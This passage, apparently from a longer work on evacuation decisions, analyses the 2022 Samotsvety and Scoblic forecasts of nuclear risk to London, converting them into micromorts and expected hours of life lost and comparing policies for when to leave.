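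## Fears of nuclear war in 2022: one person's choice counted in hours

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, some people in London wondered whether to leave in case the war turned nuclear. There was no official evacuation order. In March, Samotsvety (2022), a group with a strong record in forecasting competitions, asked eight forecasters how likely someone in London was to die in a nuclear explosion during the next month, and published the result. The forecast was partly for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good it can with limited time and money.

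### Ten hours for a month in London

The forecast multiplies four probabilities:

1. 0.067% that Russia and NATO fight a nuclear war within the month
2. 18% that a nuclear weapon then hits central London
3. 25% that a well-informed person fails to get out first
4. 78% that the explosion kills someone who is still there.

The product is about 0.0024%, or 24 micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death). Someone with 50 years left has 438,000 hours, so staying for the month shortens their life by about 10 hours on average. Samotsvety advised people not to leave, because moving would disrupt their work and be too much hassle.

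Leaving for a month was therefore worthwhile only for someone who would lose less than about 10 hours by doing so, or 20 minutes a day. Packing and travelling alone could take that long. In the notation used for the other cases, leaving would be justified only if w were at least about 1.3 million person-days, 20 times the highest weight in the Auckland comparison. Even the most worried of the eight forecasters estimated that a person would lose about two days by staying.

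Each person still has to judge how bad an hour away from home is. If it is a tenth as bad as losing an hour of life, a month away is as bad as losing 72 hours of life.

The 25% in the third step is based on the assumption that people who stay will follow the news and leave if the danger grows. Someone determined to stay whatever happened would lose about 41 hours instead of 10.

### A risk fifteen times higher

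Two weeks later, the nuclear policy researcher J. Peter Scoblic (2022) went through the same steps in *Nuclear expert comment on Samotsvety nuclear risk forecast* and reached a much higher figure.

| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war between Russia and NATO within the month | 0.067% | 0.104% | 1.6 |
| A weapon then hits London | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| The person fails to get out first | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
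| The explosion kills someone still there | 78% | 78% | 1 |
| Risk of death | 24 micromorts | 370 micromorts | 15 |
| Average loss from staying | 10 hours | 162 hours | 15 |

The estimates differ most on whether a nuclear war, once begun, would stay limited. Samotsvety's forecasters expected chances to de-escalate at every stage, and thought Russia would hesitate to attack the capital of a nuclear power. Scoblic replied that Russian doctrine includes strikes on political centres, and quoted an American general who said that a major nuclear exercise always ended in global nuclear war. Exercises are weak evidence of what frightened leaders would do, but there is no better record because nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war with each other.

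The two forecasts differ in the third step mostly because of lead time. Scoblic assumed that people would wait until Russia and NATO were already exchanging nuclear weapons, and accepted that anyone who left earlier would have a better chance. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), a blog post comparing the two forecasts, calls this step a "fake disagreement" because the answer depends on how cautious a person is and whether they have a car. Replacing Scoblic's 70% with Samotsvety's 25%, and keeping Scoblic's other figures, gives 132 micromorts, or 58 hours.

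Someone who would lose 72 hours by going away for a month should therefore stay if Samotsvety's figures are right. If Scoblic's are right, they should leave, unless they are ready to go early, in which case they should stay. Someone who would lose 300 hours should stay in all three cases. The fifteenfold difference in risk changes the answer only for people who would lose between about 10 and 162 hours by leaving.

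Scoblic lived a few blocks from the White House and wasn't leaving either. He expected conventional fighting between Russia and NATO to come before any nuclear war, and put the chance of such fighting at 5% over the next year. If it broke out, his estimates imply that a Londoner who stayed would have about a 13% chance of dying and would lose more than six years of life on average, so even a full year away would be worthwhile. Scoblic could therefore think the risk was far higher than Samotsvety did and still choose to stay for the moment.

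Later accounts misquote both forecasts. Astral Codex Ten gives the 24 micromorts as a weekly risk, although the figure covers a month. In an update that October, Samotsvety says Scoblic gave a 5% chance of a nuclear exchange within a month. That 5% was for conventional war within a year, so the misquotation makes the nuclear risk nearly 50 times too high.

### The objection to counting in hours

Scoblic also thought that micromorts and lost hours trivialise nuclear war. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and changed American politics and world affairs, but a count of the victims' lost years would cover only the deaths. He feared that policymakers would either ignore a forecast in such clinical units or conclude from the small numbers that they needn't worry.

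This is a good objection to using the 10 hours to decide how much effort to put into preventing a war, but it is weaker against the use Samotsvety had in mind. If a bomb destroys London, the damage to Britain and the world is the same whether or not one resident has left, so it doesn't bear on that resident's decision to leave. A commenter on Scoblic's post defended the unit on similar grounds, as a way to advise friends on how many hours of life they would give up to avoid a month in rented rooms.

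Samotsvety notes that the 50 years in this conversion could be adjusted for how long and how well people would live after a nuclear exchange. If survivors could expect the equivalent of only 25 ordinary years, leaving would save half as much time and the limit would fall to about 5 hours.

### The October update

By the autumn, Russia was losing ground in Ukraine, and Samotsvety asked seven forecasters for new estimates. They put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month at 5.3%. If it did, they gave a 2.5% chance that nuclear conflict would spread beyond Ukraine in the following month and, if it spread, a 14% chance that a weapon would hit London within another month. Multiplying these gives about a 0.02% chance of London being hit through this sequence of events.

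Samotsvety now estimated that someone who stayed in London for the next one to three months would lose between 2 and 300 hours. Some discussions quote 3 to 100 hours, apparently from before the group corrected an error on 4 October. Samotsvety still guessed that most readers would lose more by moving out, though the difference might be smaller than in March. It recommended leaving if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon (one meant for the battlefield) in Ukraine, which it expected to raise the risk about tenfold.

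The forecasters' estimates of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon within a month ranged from 0.1% to 27%. A commenter who checked the answers for consistency found that four of the seven forecasters had given several implausible answers. When asked directly for the chance that a nuclear weapon would hit London in October, the group gave 0.066%, more than three times the figure from multiplying the probabilities of the individual steps.

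Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest answer to each question and combined the rest with a geometric mean, which gives high estimates less influence than an ordinary average does. But expected loss depends on the ordinary average. Multiplying each forecaster's three answers together and averaging the seven results gives 0.27%, about 14 times the published figure. One forecaster accounts for 87% of that average. The method of combining the forecasts therefore matters about as much as the whole dispute with Scoblic, and neither method is clearly right. The ordinary average suits a panel whose members all deserve equal trust, and it is doubtful that these do.

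### Leaving now, later or never

Many effective altruists planned to leave major cities if Russia used a nuclear weapon. Others in the movement warned that people would overreact, as they thought many had during the Covid pandemic. They argued that people who fled could easily lose more hours to bad internet connections, isolation and constant checking of the news than they would lose on average to the risk of being killed if they stayed. They also objected to comparing leaving as soon as a nuclear weapon was used only with never leaving, since people could wait for a stronger signal.

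The table below uses the October figures to compare the average hours lost under four policies, for people who would lose 10, 100 or 500 hours by leaving. The chance that the explosion kills a person still in London is still 78%. A quarter of those who plan to leave at the first use of a nuclear weapon in Ukraine are assumed to get out too late, as are half of those who wait until nuclear war spreads further. The first share comes from the March forecast.

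| Policy | Leaving costs 10 hours | Leaving costs 100 hours | Leaving costs 500 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave now | **10** | 100 | 500 |
| Leave if Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | 17 | **22** | 43 |
| Leave if nuclear war spreads beyond Ukraine | 33 | 33 | **33** |
| Never leave | 66 | 66 | 66 |

Samotsvety's earlier trigger is best for someone who would lose 100 hours by leaving. Someone who would lose 500 does better with the later trigger, because the earlier one has a 5.3% chance of making them leave, nearly always on a false alarm. The later trigger becomes the better choice at about 320 hours, or at about 570 if 70% of those who waited failed to get out, as Scoblic estimated. The critics were right that the comparison should include a later departure, but it is better only for people who would lose many hours by leaving.

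The effect of a tenfold increase in risk depends on which step becomes more likely. If nuclear conflict were ten times as likely to spread from Ukraine, the person who would lose 100 hours by leaving should leave now, and the one who would lose 500 should leave when the first nuclear weapon is used. If Russia were ten times as likely to use a weapon in Ukraine, the first person should again leave now, but the second should still wait for the later trigger. Leaving at the first weapon would prevent more deaths than before, but would also cause ten times as many needless departures.

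The table leaves out attacks not preceded by nuclear use in Ukraine, such as one launched after a false radar warning. The forecasters put the chance of a nuclear weapon hitting London in October at 0.006% if Russia did not use one in Ukraine. Including this risk adds about 20 hours to the expected loss from every policy except leaving now. Leaving immediately would then be best for anyone who would lose less than about 39 hours by leaving, up from 17.

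### Setting a trigger in advance

In its reply to Scoblic, Samotsvety pointed to a list of triggers for leaving London drawn up by Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast popular with effective altruists. People who choose a trigger in advance don't have to do the arithmetic while frightened, much as Marzocchi and Woo hoped that a fixed threshold would help officials. But the triggering event has to raise the risk past the person's own limit. An event that doubled the March risk would have raised the loss from staying to about 20 hours, too little to justify losing 100 hours by moving.

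The plan also needs a rule for coming home. A commenter on the October forecast pointed out that leaving looks very different if the danger lasts two weeks than if it lasts six months. The forecasts suggest a long wait. They imply that if Russia used a nuclear weapon, the chance of a nuclear weapon hitting London would be 0.36% within about two months and 2.2% within about two years. The average monthly risk after the first two months would still be about half what it was at the start, so it would be hard to justify returning after a few weeks just because time had passed. However, these long-range answers were among the least consistent in the forecast, and some forecasters expected most of the danger to come early.

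### Years in which nothing happened

Past experience may also lead people to choose their triggers badly. Ulrik Horn argues in *The Hidden Asymmetry in Personal Preparedness* (2025), an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, that most people have waited through many alarming reports without harm and rarely, if ever, regretted it. They also remember people who prepared early for nothing, such as those who stockpiled food before the year 2000 in case computers failed. Horn thinks this teaches people to act too late, and uses the Joplin tornado as an example.

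A commenter replied that people are right to learn from false alarms to wait, because each one is evidence that the signal is unreliable. Horn agreed that a full calculation must include the downsides of acting early and how often alarms are false, but worried that people go further and conclude that waiting is usually safe.

Both have a point, and a calculation shows how much false alarms should change someone's mind. Suppose a person thinks a certain kind of alarm is right either 10% or 1% of the time, and considers the two rates equally likely. They should then put the chance that an alarm is right at 5.5%. After 20 false alarms, that chance falls to about 2.2%. If leaving does 4% as much harm as a disaster would, the person was right to leave at first but should now stay. If leaving does 1% as much harm, they should still leave.

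When a danger is fatal, a person's own years without harm are a biased sample, because only survivors can look back on their experience. The record of what happened to other people, as at Armero, is a better guide.

Waiting can remove the choice to leave. Horn gives the example of Ukraine, where men of fighting age could leave before the invasion, but martial law then barred them from crossing the border. A Londoner who plans to leave later is relying on open roads and somewhere to stay, so the chance of getting out deserves as much attention as the chance of war.

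Events since 2022 support triggers based on actions rather than threats. According to *Nuclear risk during the Russo-Ukrainian war (2022–present)*, Ukraine and its allies have crossed several of Russia's declared "red lines" without a nuclear response. In June 2025, for example, Ukrainian drones attacked bombers from Russia's nuclear forces. Someone who left London each time a red line was crossed would have made several needless trips, which they could have avoided by waiting for Russia to use a nuclear weapon.
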